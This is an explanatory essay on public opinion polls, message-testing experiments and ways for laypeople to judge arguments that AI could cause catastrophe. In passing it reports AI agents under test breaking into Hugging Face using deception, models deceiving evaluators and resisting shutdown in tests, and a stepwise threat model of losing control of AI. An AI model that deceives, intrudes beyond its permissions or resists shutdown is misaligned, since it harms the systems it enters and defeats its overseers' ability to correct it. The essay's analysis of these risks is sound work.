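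YouGov described concern about AI as rising quickly in September, and its *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported a similar trend in Britain after that month's warnings. These findings are consistent with the warnings having had some effect, but also with a steady rise that began long before.

### Fearing AI while distrusting its makers

Quinnipiac also asked how much people trusted the leaders of AI companies. Only 3% trusted them a lot and 21% trusted them somewhat, while 74% had little trust or none. Yet these leaders were among the most prominent people warning about AI, and 73% of the public shared their concern about human survival. At least 47% of Americans must therefore have shared this concern while having little or no trust in the leaders (73 + 74 − 100 = 47).

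Americans could dismiss company leaders' warnings about AI and still be worried about it. A listener who gives no weight to a warning should keep the opinion they already had, and most Americans were worried about AI before 2026. Besides hearing from company leaders, they had heard from academics, seen films, used the technology and read about the break-ins.

Distrust of AI developers can increase worry about AI. In 1999, Americans' fear of the year 2000 problem fell as their confidence in the repairs rose. Someone who believes AI could be very dangerous and does not trust its developers to be careful has two reasons to be afraid. The finding that people feared human misuse more than independent AI agents fits this explanation.

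People can also think someone is sincere without trusting them. In the *Politico* poll, about half of Americans thought that AI leaders who warned of human extinction believed their own warnings, and 26% thought the warnings were marketing to make AI seem more powerful or important. A person might accept that Amodei is frightened and still not trust him, because his company keeps building the technology he fears.

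The theory that AI companies use warnings as marketing has some basis. Anthropic suggested in June 2026 that the world might benefit from slower AI development, days after it filed confidentially to go public. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) noted that critics had long accused the company of "doom marketing". Other critics told Axios that the companies wanted regulations that would protect them from smaller competitors.

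The theory fits Coxon less well. He resigned two months before he would have received his shares in Anthropic, and told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Like the biologists' decision to pause their work in 1974, his resignation is good evidence that he was sincere but not that he was right.

The public also did not seem to trust warnings more when they came from people like themselves. Rethink Priorities' surveys found that women were more likely than men to expect harm from AI and to support regulating it. One reader of the organization's research suggested that people might dismiss the danger because most of those warning about it were "nerdy white men", but in that case women should have been less worried than men.

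Most Americans want independent checks on AI, as might be expected of people who fear a technology and distrust its makers. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development, and 9% opposed it.

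## Which messages about AI risk persuade people

National polls show how worried people are about AI, but they rarely show which warnings had an effect. Researchers can test this by giving people a particular message and measuring what changes. Several teams have done this since 2024, and some of them also campaign on AI risk.

A message persuades people if they come to believe its claim, mobilizes them if they act on it, for example by signing a petition, and informs them if their beliefs become more accurate. It can do one of these without the others. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered American voters in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. Only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues, and only about 2% both expected extinction and named AI. Judging by these rounded figures, voters who expected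 extinction were barely more likely than others to treat AI as a priority.

### Changing people's estimates

In 2024 the research group AI Impacts asked about 570 Americans how likely very advanced AI was to cause human extinction or take away most of humanity's power, then asked again after each person had read one of eleven short arguments. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports that in the main round of 500 people, which had no counterarguments, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% gave the same answer. The average estimate rose by 1.3 percentage points. If people were equally likely to raise or lower their estimates, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 7% of the time, so the arguments may have had no effect.

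One of the eleven arguments, a control, was only that AI might contribute a great deal to music production. The researchers introduced it, like the others, as a reason to think AI might threaten humanity. It was among the three least effective at raising people's estimates, but people rated it the third most compelling. Overall, its results were similar to those of the real arguments, which suggests that many participants could not tell a relevant argument from an irrelevant one, or did not read closely.

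In an earlier round, the researchers listed counterarguments under each argument. Of 40 people, 21 then lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 left them unchanged. This small round may be the more realistic one, because people usually hear objections outside experiments too.

The argument that experts take the danger seriously did worst, although people who warn about AI use it constantly. It gave 5% as an example of the probability that experts put on extinction, while participants had started with an average estimate of 24% and a median of 11%. One reader suggested that this explains the result, since anyone who trusted the experts had good reason to become less worried. The arguments that most raised estimates described ordinary human activity getting out of control, such as people building catastrophic tools. But only about 45 people read each argument, and AI Impacts calls the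 poll "small and scrappy", so the ranking could easily change in a larger study.

A live event at Harvard in March 2026 produced a bigger change. Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that AI could kill everyone. He spent 13 minutes summarizing the case made in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions.

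*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that among the 89 people who completed surveys before and after the event, the average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The change depended on how much people already knew about the subject.

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
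|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers moved furthest, which makes sense because they had the most to learn. The experts had probably heard the arguments before, so the fact that only two of the ten changed their answers is weak evidence about whether the arguments are sound.

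The audience's estimates rose even though Kestin raised objections, perhaps because Soares could answer them on the spot. But these people had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and half of the roughly 180 attendees are missing from the results. Those who found the talk unconvincing may have been less likely to fill in the second survey, and others may have felt pressure to agree with a speaker they had just heard. The study also had no comparison group, and Soares helped measure the effect of his own talk.

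Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 97 Americans excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks and other serious harms from AI. Afterwards the readers had a less positive view of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. It was unclear whether they had become more afraid of losing control of AI. The researchers asked the same question about AI's effect on society before and after the reading, but they asked different questions about safety testing and control, so some of the change in answers on those two topics might come from the questions.

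In the main part of the experiment, another 718 people read neutral descriptions of AI. Some versions described AI in human terms, such as how models "think", and others avoided this. The wording made little difference to what people believed about AI.

### Jobs, children and extinction

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) wanted to know which messages would make people act. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling.

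Messages about jobs scored highest on average. Those about children also did very well and were the most consistent. Existential risk came last. It was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, although 18- to 24-year-olds ranked it fourth of six. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but seldom thought of politics as the answer, and often felt it was up to them to retrain.

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations for why messages about existential risk do poorly: people avoid thinking about death, they underestimate how fast exponential growth can be, and they engage less with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. They acknowledge that nobody has directly tested these explanations for messages about AI. The Harvard results do not fit the first explanation very well, since none of the newcomers lowered their estimates after an hour of talk about extinction.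 However, people who hate thinking about death probably did not attend.

The method can only rank messages against each other, so some theme has to come last even if every message is effective. The result therefore doesn't show that warnings of extinction put people off, or whether anyone believed the messages or would have signed a petition. Three short messages are a small sample of what someone could say about extinction, and the test took place before the AI break-ins and resignations of 2026.

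Treating children and extinction as separate themes may also have hidden how people connect them. *Parents confront a new fear* (Shammas, 2026) reports that after the September warnings, some parents worried that AI might end humanity before their children grew up. A message about that fear would combine a theme from the top of the ranking with one from the bottom.

The researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and they say openly that they want to mobilize the public to demand rules for AI. They fear extinction themselves, but they conclude that people who share this fear should talk about something else first, so their conclusion is not simply a convenient one.

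In a survey of almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies, Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, randomly varied the party and AI policy of an imaginary candidate. Voters were more likely to say they would support candidates who wanted to make AI companies liable for harms to children. The institute had publicly opposed federal limits on state AI laws. The experiment included no candidate who wanted to prevent extinction, so it can't show whether a message about extinction would win more votes than one about harms to children.

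### What a real incident added

One of the break-ins of summer 2026 was at Hugging Face, a company that hosts shared AI models. AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke in that July, and they used deception.

Engagious, an American message-testing company, was running focus groups on AI at the time. It held two rounds, on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. These were dial tests, in which people turn a dial up or down as they listen to show how they react to each part of a message.

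In the first round of dial tests, Engagious used a script that cited warnings of a catastrophe from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run leading AI companies, as the reason to worry. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with a simple account of the Hugging Face break-in. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. They no longer dismissed the future dangers as implausible scaremongering.

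The second script presented AI's dangers in this order:

1. Present problems, including lost jobs, data centres, harm to children and loss of privacy.
2. The break-in, as an example of an emerging problem.
3. Future catastrophes, in which people use AI to do enormous harm or seize control, or AI itself threatens humanity.
4. Specific laws that might help.

Engagious had planned from the start to establish credibility with familiar problems before mentioning catastrophe, but it had not expected to also need a real example of harm.

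Participants in the second round mentioned *The Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and several episodes of *Star Trek*. The script's admission that the danger sounded like science fiction may have prompted these comparisons, which do not seem to have made the danger look silly.

The break-in was probably not the only reason the second script did better. Besides admitting the resemblance to films, Engagious had dropped the claim that AI makes people "dumber", which AI users did not accept about themselves, and said instead that it is dehumanizing. Engagious made these changes together, so nobody can tell how much each one mattered. The company does not report the number of participants or name a client. A few focus groups can suggest which messages are worth testing, but they cannot show how many Americans would react the same way.

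Support for new rules did not depend on fear of catastrophe. In the first round, people supported all six of the policies on offer whether or not they worried about future disasters. The policies were:

- government testing of AI systems;
- mandatory reports of worrying incidents;
- a "kill switch" for emergencies;
- stricter export controls on AI chips;
- freedom for states to pass AI safety laws if Congress does nothing;
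- more say for citizens over data centres.

Conservatives accepted regulation grudgingly and preferred specific measures to "more regulation" in general. Some conservative men feared that China would ignore any limits the United States adopted, and most of those men wanted a binding international agreement. Some liberals doubted that companies would obey the rules or that the government could enforce them.

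Engagious also tested an optimistic script about AI, and participants didn't believe many of its promises about health, food and the economy. This is weak evidence about which script is more persuasive unless we know that the company wrote both with equal care.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics argue that warnings of extinction draw attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and fake pornography, and that this suits technology companies. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested for this distraction in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024.

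Participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about either extinction and other catastrophes, AI's immediate harms, or its benefits. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the writing style the same across topics.

The catastrophic headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who read them rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, as the critics would predict. But the evidence was borderline after correcting for the large number of tests, and the effect did not recur in the third and largest experiment. Every group in that experiment, including the one that had just read about extinction, thought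 immediate harms were more likely than catastrophic ones.

This is the best-designed of the message studies, with large samples, random assignment and predictions registered in advance. Its results contradict the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry to divide between dangers. A blog post, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, goes further and uses them to argue that warnings about extinction do not distract from AI's other harms. But the critics are also concerned about what journalists cover and what politicians spend their time on. Front-page space is limited, so a story about extinction might displace one about biased software even if readers could worry about both. The experiments measured opinions shortly after people read a few headlines, so they cannot settle that part of the dispute.

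### Everyday harms or the extreme claim?

Trippenbach and colleagues think campaigners should lead with AI's effects on jobs, children and relationships. They expect worries about different harms to combine into a general demand for regulation, much as concerns about air quality, wildlife and energy came to be seen as one issue, "the environment". Some of the resulting rules would also help to prevent a catastrophe. For example, if Congress passed a law because chatbots had encouraged suicides, the law might require companies to test models before release, allow independent audits and protect whistleblowers. Trippenbach and colleagues admit that politicians might instead choose superficial measures, such as age limits on chatbots.

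Soares argues in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* that people who fear extinction from AI should say so plainly. He writes that listeners notice when a speaker seems ashamed of a belief and treat it as shameful. He adds that they become suspicious when the proposed remedy is much too small for the danger. He gives the example of SB 1047, a California bill that more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports, and asks why its supporters would propose only paperwork if they really thought AI might kill everyone.

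After the bill failed, a friend of Soares who had helped write it concluded that a milder version might have passed. Soares concluded that politicians had never understood that the bill was about extinction. He concedes that the failure is consistent with both views.

Soares's main evidence is advance praise for his book. He recalls approaching about seven national security professionals; five praised it strongly and one gave a qualified statement. But most of the elected officials and people working in AI he asked declined to comment, and he reports these responses in an essay where he also asks readers to order the book. Endorsements from a few prominent people are also weak evidence of how the public would respond.

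He also advises speakers to ask sceptics what they know that Nobel prizewinners and the heads of AI laboratories do not. The tests give little support for this advice. Expert opinion was the least effective argument in the AI Impacts poll, and conservatives in the Engagious groups were unmoved by warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei.

Public opinion may have shifted since both sides made their case. In spring 2026, volunteers canvassing for candidates concerned about AI safety reported in *Voters are surprisingly open to talking about AI risk* that voters had become willing to discuss existential risk within about six months. These were campaigners' impressions, and voters willing to discuss "AI risk" may be thinking about jobs.

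The better strategy probably depends on what a campaigner wants. People in the Engagious groups already supported testing and incident reports without fearing a catastrophe, so a campaign for those measures may not need to mention extinction. A campaign to stop companies from building more powerful AI would ask people to give up much more, and lost jobs or harmful chatbots might not seem reason enough. Campaigners would then have to explain the larger danger. The Engagious script suggests a compromise of starting with familiar harms and then stating the extreme claim openly. No randomized experiment has compared that order with the reverse.

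### Would the message work if it were false?

A campaigner may care only whether a message persuades people, but listeners need to know whether it makes their beliefs more accurate. They can ask whether the message would be just as convincing if its claim were false. If so, its persuasiveness is no evidence for the claim (a likelihood ratio of 1).

A confident manner fails this test because a sincere crank can be as confident as a careful scientist. So Soares's advice on how to speak may make a warning more persuasive without making it more informative. The control argument about music suggests that a message can seem compelling even when it is irrelevant to the claim.

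Messages about AI's effects on jobs and children may be accurate, but they would persuade people equally well whether or not AI could cause human extinction. Someone who supports safety testing after hearing them has therefore learned nothing about extinction. A campaigner who mainly wants the tests to prevent a catastrophe can honestly use these messages, but should also state that purpose.

The account of the Hugging Face break-in does better, because the event happened and listeners can check it in the news. Such a break-in is also more likely if developers have trouble controlling their systems, so people who became more worried about control were responding to real evidence. Engagious overstates the case when it says science fiction had become "science reality", since a break-in is very far from the end of humanity. An equally well-told invented story might have horrified the same participants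 just as much.

Reassuring messages need the same scrutiny. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) recommends describing AI as a computer program that finds patterns in large amounts of data and "isn't aware or conscious like humans are". The institute's research on the subject involved 8,255 American adults, according to its *Methods Supplement* (2026). In focus groups and interviews, people who had feared AI might take over seemed calmer after reading that it is not conscious. The institute wants the public to think less about existential threats and more about how biased data harms poor and minority communities.

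However, whether AI is conscious has little bearing on whether it is dangerous. People who warn about AI fear what it might do, and a system can break into computers or help someone make a weapon whether or not it is aware of anything. The statement would therefore calm people equally well if the danger were real. The institute also advises explaining how people choose the data, design the systems and decide how to use them. This is more relevant because it concerns how much control people have.

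## How to assess an argument that AI is dangerous

People tend to give one of a few reasons for dismissing or accepting warnings about AI. Some of these reasons are evidence about AI, while others concern only the speaker. The likelihood ratios in the table are rough judgments of how far each reason should shift the odds that AI could cause a catastrophe.

| Reason | What it bears on | Rough likelihood ratio |
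|---|---|---|
| It sounds ridiculous | The claim, weakly | 0.5 to 0.9 |
| Past predictions of doom failed | The starting odds | 1, if the starting odds already allow for it |
| The people warning us profit from it | The speaker | 1, but their word counts for less |
| Experts disagree | The claim | About 1 |
| The probabilities are invented | The estimates | 1 |
| A famous person believes it | Mostly the speaker | 1 to 1.2 |
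| The story is vivid | Neither | 1 |
| The stakes are enormous | What to do about it | 1 |

*A list of good heuristics that the case for AI x-risk fails*, by the AI researcher David Krueger, collects several of the reasons people dismiss warnings of existential risk ("x-risk") from AI. Krueger writes that nobody has time to study every alarming idea, so people need quick ways to decide which ones deserve attention. He lists eight tests that usually work well but that the case for AI risk fails. The case seems to come from outsiders, doomsayers have a poor record, nobody explains how the disaster would happen, and it resembles science fiction. The claim is also untestable and extreme, the danger is far off, and the idea contradicts researchers' experience of their own weak systems.

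One reader, a senior safety researcher, objected that some items were strawmen, since Krueger knew that experts in the field were worried too. The item about feeble systems is now out of date. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) reports that leading AI systems can now program, do mathematics and research, and work coherently for long periods. Asking how the disaster would happen is still a good test.

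### "It sounds ridiculous"

An online essay, *Formalizing the “AI x-risk is unlikely because it is ridiculous” argument*, turns this gut feeling into several arguments. One is that the amount people produce and consume has grown for 12,000 years despite wars and plagues, so it will probably keep growing. But, as with the colliders, survival so far is weak evidence, because only survivors can look back on it. A reader pointed out that the essay's growth curve breaks down in 2047 and gives no predictions after that.

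A subtler argument is that, among the ideas people hear about, those that would make good science fiction films are less likely to be sound. Suppose that one idea in ten is sound, one in ten would make a good film, and the two qualities are unrelated. Suppose also that people hear only about ideas with at least one of these qualities. Out of 1,000 ideas, they would hear about 190, of which 100 (53%) would be sound. But of the 100 that would make good films, only 10 (10%) would be sound.

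Learning that an idea suits a film therefore lowers the chance that it is sound from 53% to 10%, which was the chance for any idea before people heard about it. The film explains the idea's fame, so that fame is no longer a reason to believe it, but the film isn't evidence against the idea. The fear of AI also has a source outside films. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) traces one version to I. J. Good, who suggested in 1965 that a sufficiently capable machine could help design still more capable ones.

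The essay also argues that clever theories often fail in unforeseen ways. Its author still put the risk from AI at about 60% after allowing for this. Several readers replied that such arguments help people decide whether a subject is worth their time, but that people should mostly set them aside after examining the evidence. That seems right, because a listener who has found a specific weakness in the case for AI risk no longer needs to judge it by how it sounds.

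### "Past predictions of doom failed"

Critics can point out that people have made perhaps a hundred major inventions since they began farming, and none has killed everyone. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Scott Alexander counters that a more intelligent species has succeeded a less intelligent one in the human family about a dozen times, and the older species has always disappeared. The first count suggests a risk near 0% and the second a risk near 100%.

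Alexander's count is unreliable, because a species can disappear by gradually evolving into its successor. But his point is that neither count shows whether advanced AI is more like an invention or a new species. Even if AI is a typical invention, 100 inventions without an extinction would be consistent with a risk of up to about 3% per invention.

Past warnings that failed matter when a listener chooses the starting odds, which should be low for any claim of extinction. It is a mistake to count those failures again later, as though each new argument about AI had also failed. Not all past warnings failed, and Mazur judged 18 of 31 old health warnings valid.

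### "The people warning us profit from it"

Someone who warns about AI can gain attention, donations or, if they run an AI company, investors. The strongest version of the objection to these motives is that such people would issue the same warning whether or not it was true. Even then, a listener has no reason to become more confident that AI is safe. The exception is when a skilled advocate with every reason to persuade offers only weak arguments, because there may be no better ones.

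AI companies also have an obvious motive to deny danger. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) compares them with tobacco companies, which assured the public for years that cigarettes were safe. People whose careers and investments depend on AI may also find it hard to accept that their work is dangerous. Since some motives favor exaggerating the danger and others favor denying it, a listener has to ask what a particular speaker wants.

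"Pacing the Frontier", an appeal for ways to slow AI development, had 1,134 signatories on 28 July, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy of its signatory list (akrolsmir, *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). The anonymous signatories gained no fame, and a slowdown could reduce the value of any shares they held, but they may still have hoped to hold back competitors. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reports that China called the companies' appeals a "Cold War tactic".

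### "Experts disagree"

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe from below 0.01% (Yann LeCun) to 99.9% (Roman Yampolskiy), with Geoffrey Hinton at 10–20%. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

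Surveys give a better picture of the whole field than famous individuals do. AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 researchers in 2023, according to its *FAQ*. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey in which a University College London team asked researchers in more than 90 countries an open question. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked a smaller group what they knew and believed about AI safety.

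| Survey | Replies | Response rate | Question or statement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | 2,778, of whom 1,321 answered this question | 15% | Probability of AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Karanam | 3,718 analysed | 4% | "What worries you most about AI?" | 3.4% named existential risk, 10.6% malicious use |
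| Field | 111 | 10% | "Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks" | 77% agreed |

The first two results are compatible because a researcher who sees a 5% chance of extinction may still worry more about criminals using AI, which is already happening.

With response rates this low, worried people might have been more likely to reply. AI Impacts tried to prevent this by paying respondents and describing the subject only as "the future of AI progress". It also looked separately at respondents who had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines, and their median was also 5%. This is good evidence that committed campaigners did not produce the result, but it also suggests that the figure reflects little expertise, since people who had barely considered the question gave the same answer.

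Someone can know how to build AI without knowing the arguments about its dangers. One of the central arguments is instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. In Field's survey, 21% of respondents knew this idea well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. Among respondents familiar with scalable oversight (ways to supervise AI that is more capable than its supervisors), 15% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

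Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity. In *Facing AI extinction* (2023), an AI researcher similarly complains that colleagues dismissed outsiders as ignorant without knowing their arguments. But people who already fear AI are more likely to read about its dangers, so the fear may come first. The links were also weak, with a correlation of −0.23 between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated. Reading a short passage about AI safety barely changed respondents' opinions, though one passage may be too little to change an expert's mind. Most of the safety researchers in this small sample came from one fellowship programme, which also funded the survey.

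Opinion may have changed since these surveys. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a newer survey favoured slowing or stopping the most advanced development. A person could support that policy while thinking extinction unlikely.

Whether or not AI is dangerous, experts would probably disagree about it at this stage, as they did about CFCs in 1975, so their disagreement is a poor reason to dismiss the danger. It does rule out the claims that no serious researcher is worried and that all of them are.

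### "The probabilities are invented"

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this objection most carefully, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They say a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways:

- by counting similar past events, as car insurers do, but nothing similar to extinction by AI has happened;
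- by calculating from a reliable theory, as astronomers partly can for asteroids, but nobody has such a theory of AI and the people who govern it;
- by relying on judgment, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The forecasters had months to persuade each other, and few changed their minds.

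A forecaster's good record on other questions does not show that their estimate of the danger from AI is right. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and another who is equally good but never gives a probability below 1%. With the logarithmic score, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first was better. The second could therefore overstate every risk below 1% without this showing in their record.

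This is a strong case against treating 3% or 0.38% as a measurement, but a bad estimate of a danger doesn't make the danger smaller. Alexander calls the opposite mistake the "Safe Uncertainty Fallacy", which is concluding that AI will be fine because nobody can predict what it will do. If astronomers saw a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching the Earth, people wouldn't be reassured by being unable to predict what it would do.

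Alexander goes too far when he says that someone who knows nothing about a statement should give it a 50% chance. He rightly objects to people who list a hundred possible futures and give extinction 1%, but the same objection applies to listing only two and giving each 50%. His starship example also helps his case because a starship already sounds threatening.

Narayanan and Kapoor favour government policies that would help even if the risk from AI were negligible. They oppose restricting AI development, which they say would probably increase the risk. One reader asked how they could know this if the future is so uncertain. Their claim about restrictions is also a forecast, even without a number attached. They had already argued that people who want to limit others' freedom have the burden of proof. That is a reasonable political principle, but it does not help anyone judge how dangerous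 AI is.

Policymakers can also make decisions without a single estimate of the risk. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, recommends other ways to handle the uncertainty. A simple one is to check whether a decision would be the same under the lowest and highest estimates.

### Poor reasons to believe

Many people cite Hinton, a Nobel prizewinner, as a reason to fear AI, but one famous researcher's alarm is weak evidence by itself because a listener can find a famous name for almost any conclusion. If 20 leading researchers each had a 10% chance of becoming alarmed even when there was no danger, the chance that at least one would be alarmed is 88%. Hearing that a famous researcher is alarmed should therefore multiply the odds that AI is dangerous by at most 1.14 (1 divided by 0.88). The share of researchers who are alarmed is more informative, as are the reasons the famous person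 gives.

A vivid story can persuade people for the wrong reason, because each added detail makes it easier to picture but less likely to come true. A story with five steps, each 70% likely, is only 17% likely overall. Michael Shermer, who founded the Skeptics Society, argues that doomsday scenarios need a long chain of events and fail if any one of them doesn't happen. This is right about a single story, but other routes might lead to the same disaster. A story can show that at least one route makes sense, and a listener should then look for the steps that every route shares.

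The size of a possible loss helps determine how much to spend on preventing it, but it isn't evidence that the loss will happen. Some people think the stakes are so large that any probability of disaster, however small, justifies action. This reasoning leads to Pascal's mugging, and it could equally support opposite policies, since Narayanan and Kapoor think restrictions would raise the risk of extinction.

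### A procedure for laypeople

The first step is to state the claim precisely. In September 2026, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). "Meaningful" and "very near" are vague, so a listener might restate the claim as "within ten years, people will permanently lose control of an AI system, with catastrophic results".

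Next, the listener can break the claim into steps. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) does this in more detail, starting with whether very capable systems would pursue goals at all, and then looks for weaknesses in the case. Four steps are enough here. The percentages illustrate how two imaginary listeners might answer, and each assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

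| Step | Seen by December 2026? | Sceptical listener | Worried listener |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies build AI that could outwit the people supervising it | Partly | 50% | 90% |
| The AI pursues aims its developers did not intend | Yes, on a small scale | 30% | 80% |
| Developers fail to notice or correct this in time | Only briefly | 10% | 50% |
| The AI gains enough power that nobody can stop it, and the result is a catastrophe | No | 10% | 50% |
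| All four | No | 0.15% | 18% |

Checking what has already happened keeps the argument tied to evidence. On the first step, AI already helps with research, but *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* distinguishes this from AI that keeps improving its successors with little human direction, which nobody has yet demonstrated. On the second, people who want regulation say that AI models have deceived evaluators and resisted being shut down in controlled tests, according to the *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) from AIPI, an American think tank that polls voters. The Hugging Face break-in is stronger evidence because it affected a real company, whereas researchers may design tests to provoke bad behaviour. It showed that developers can fail to stop an AI in time, but not that they would lose control for good.

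The listener should then find out what informed opponents concede. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that it may be too late by the time there is concrete evidence of an existential risk. In Field's survey, 43% thought people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI, but 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth held both views. On the other side, Conitzer, who takes the danger of self-improving AI seriously, says researchers lack even a clear framework for thinking about its likely results. The two sides therefore disagree more about whether people could keep correcting AI than about whether it can misbehave.

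It helps to decide in advance what evidence would change one's mind. A sceptic might become more worried if an AI copied itself to outside computers and its developers could not remove it for weeks, or if AI began to design better AI with almost no human help. A worried person might relax if independent testers could reliably detect deception and found that unauthorized behaviour became rarer as systems became more capable. Each of these events is much more likely if one side is right than if the other is. A new celebrity warning or another year without extinction would be weak evidence for either side.

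Finally, the listener can compare the cost of a precaution with the loss it might prevent. Suppose mandatory safety tests would cost one ten-thousandth as much as the catastrophe and prevent a tenth of the risk. The tests are worth having if the probability of catastrophe is above 0.1%, so both listeners should support them. According to AIPI, opponents say premature rules would sacrifice AI's benefits and give ground to China. Anyone who agrees should use a higher cost in the comparison.

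Halting development would require a greater sacrifice. If that sacrifice were a fiftieth as large as the loss from the catastrophe, and halting halved the risk, the threshold would be 4%, and only the worried listener should support a halt. The choice also depends on what rivals do, a problem Conitzer analyses with game theory. If one country stopped while others continued, the halt might prevent only a tenth of the risk. The threshold would be 20%, so even the worried listener should oppose stopping alone, but could still support an agreement that bound everyone.
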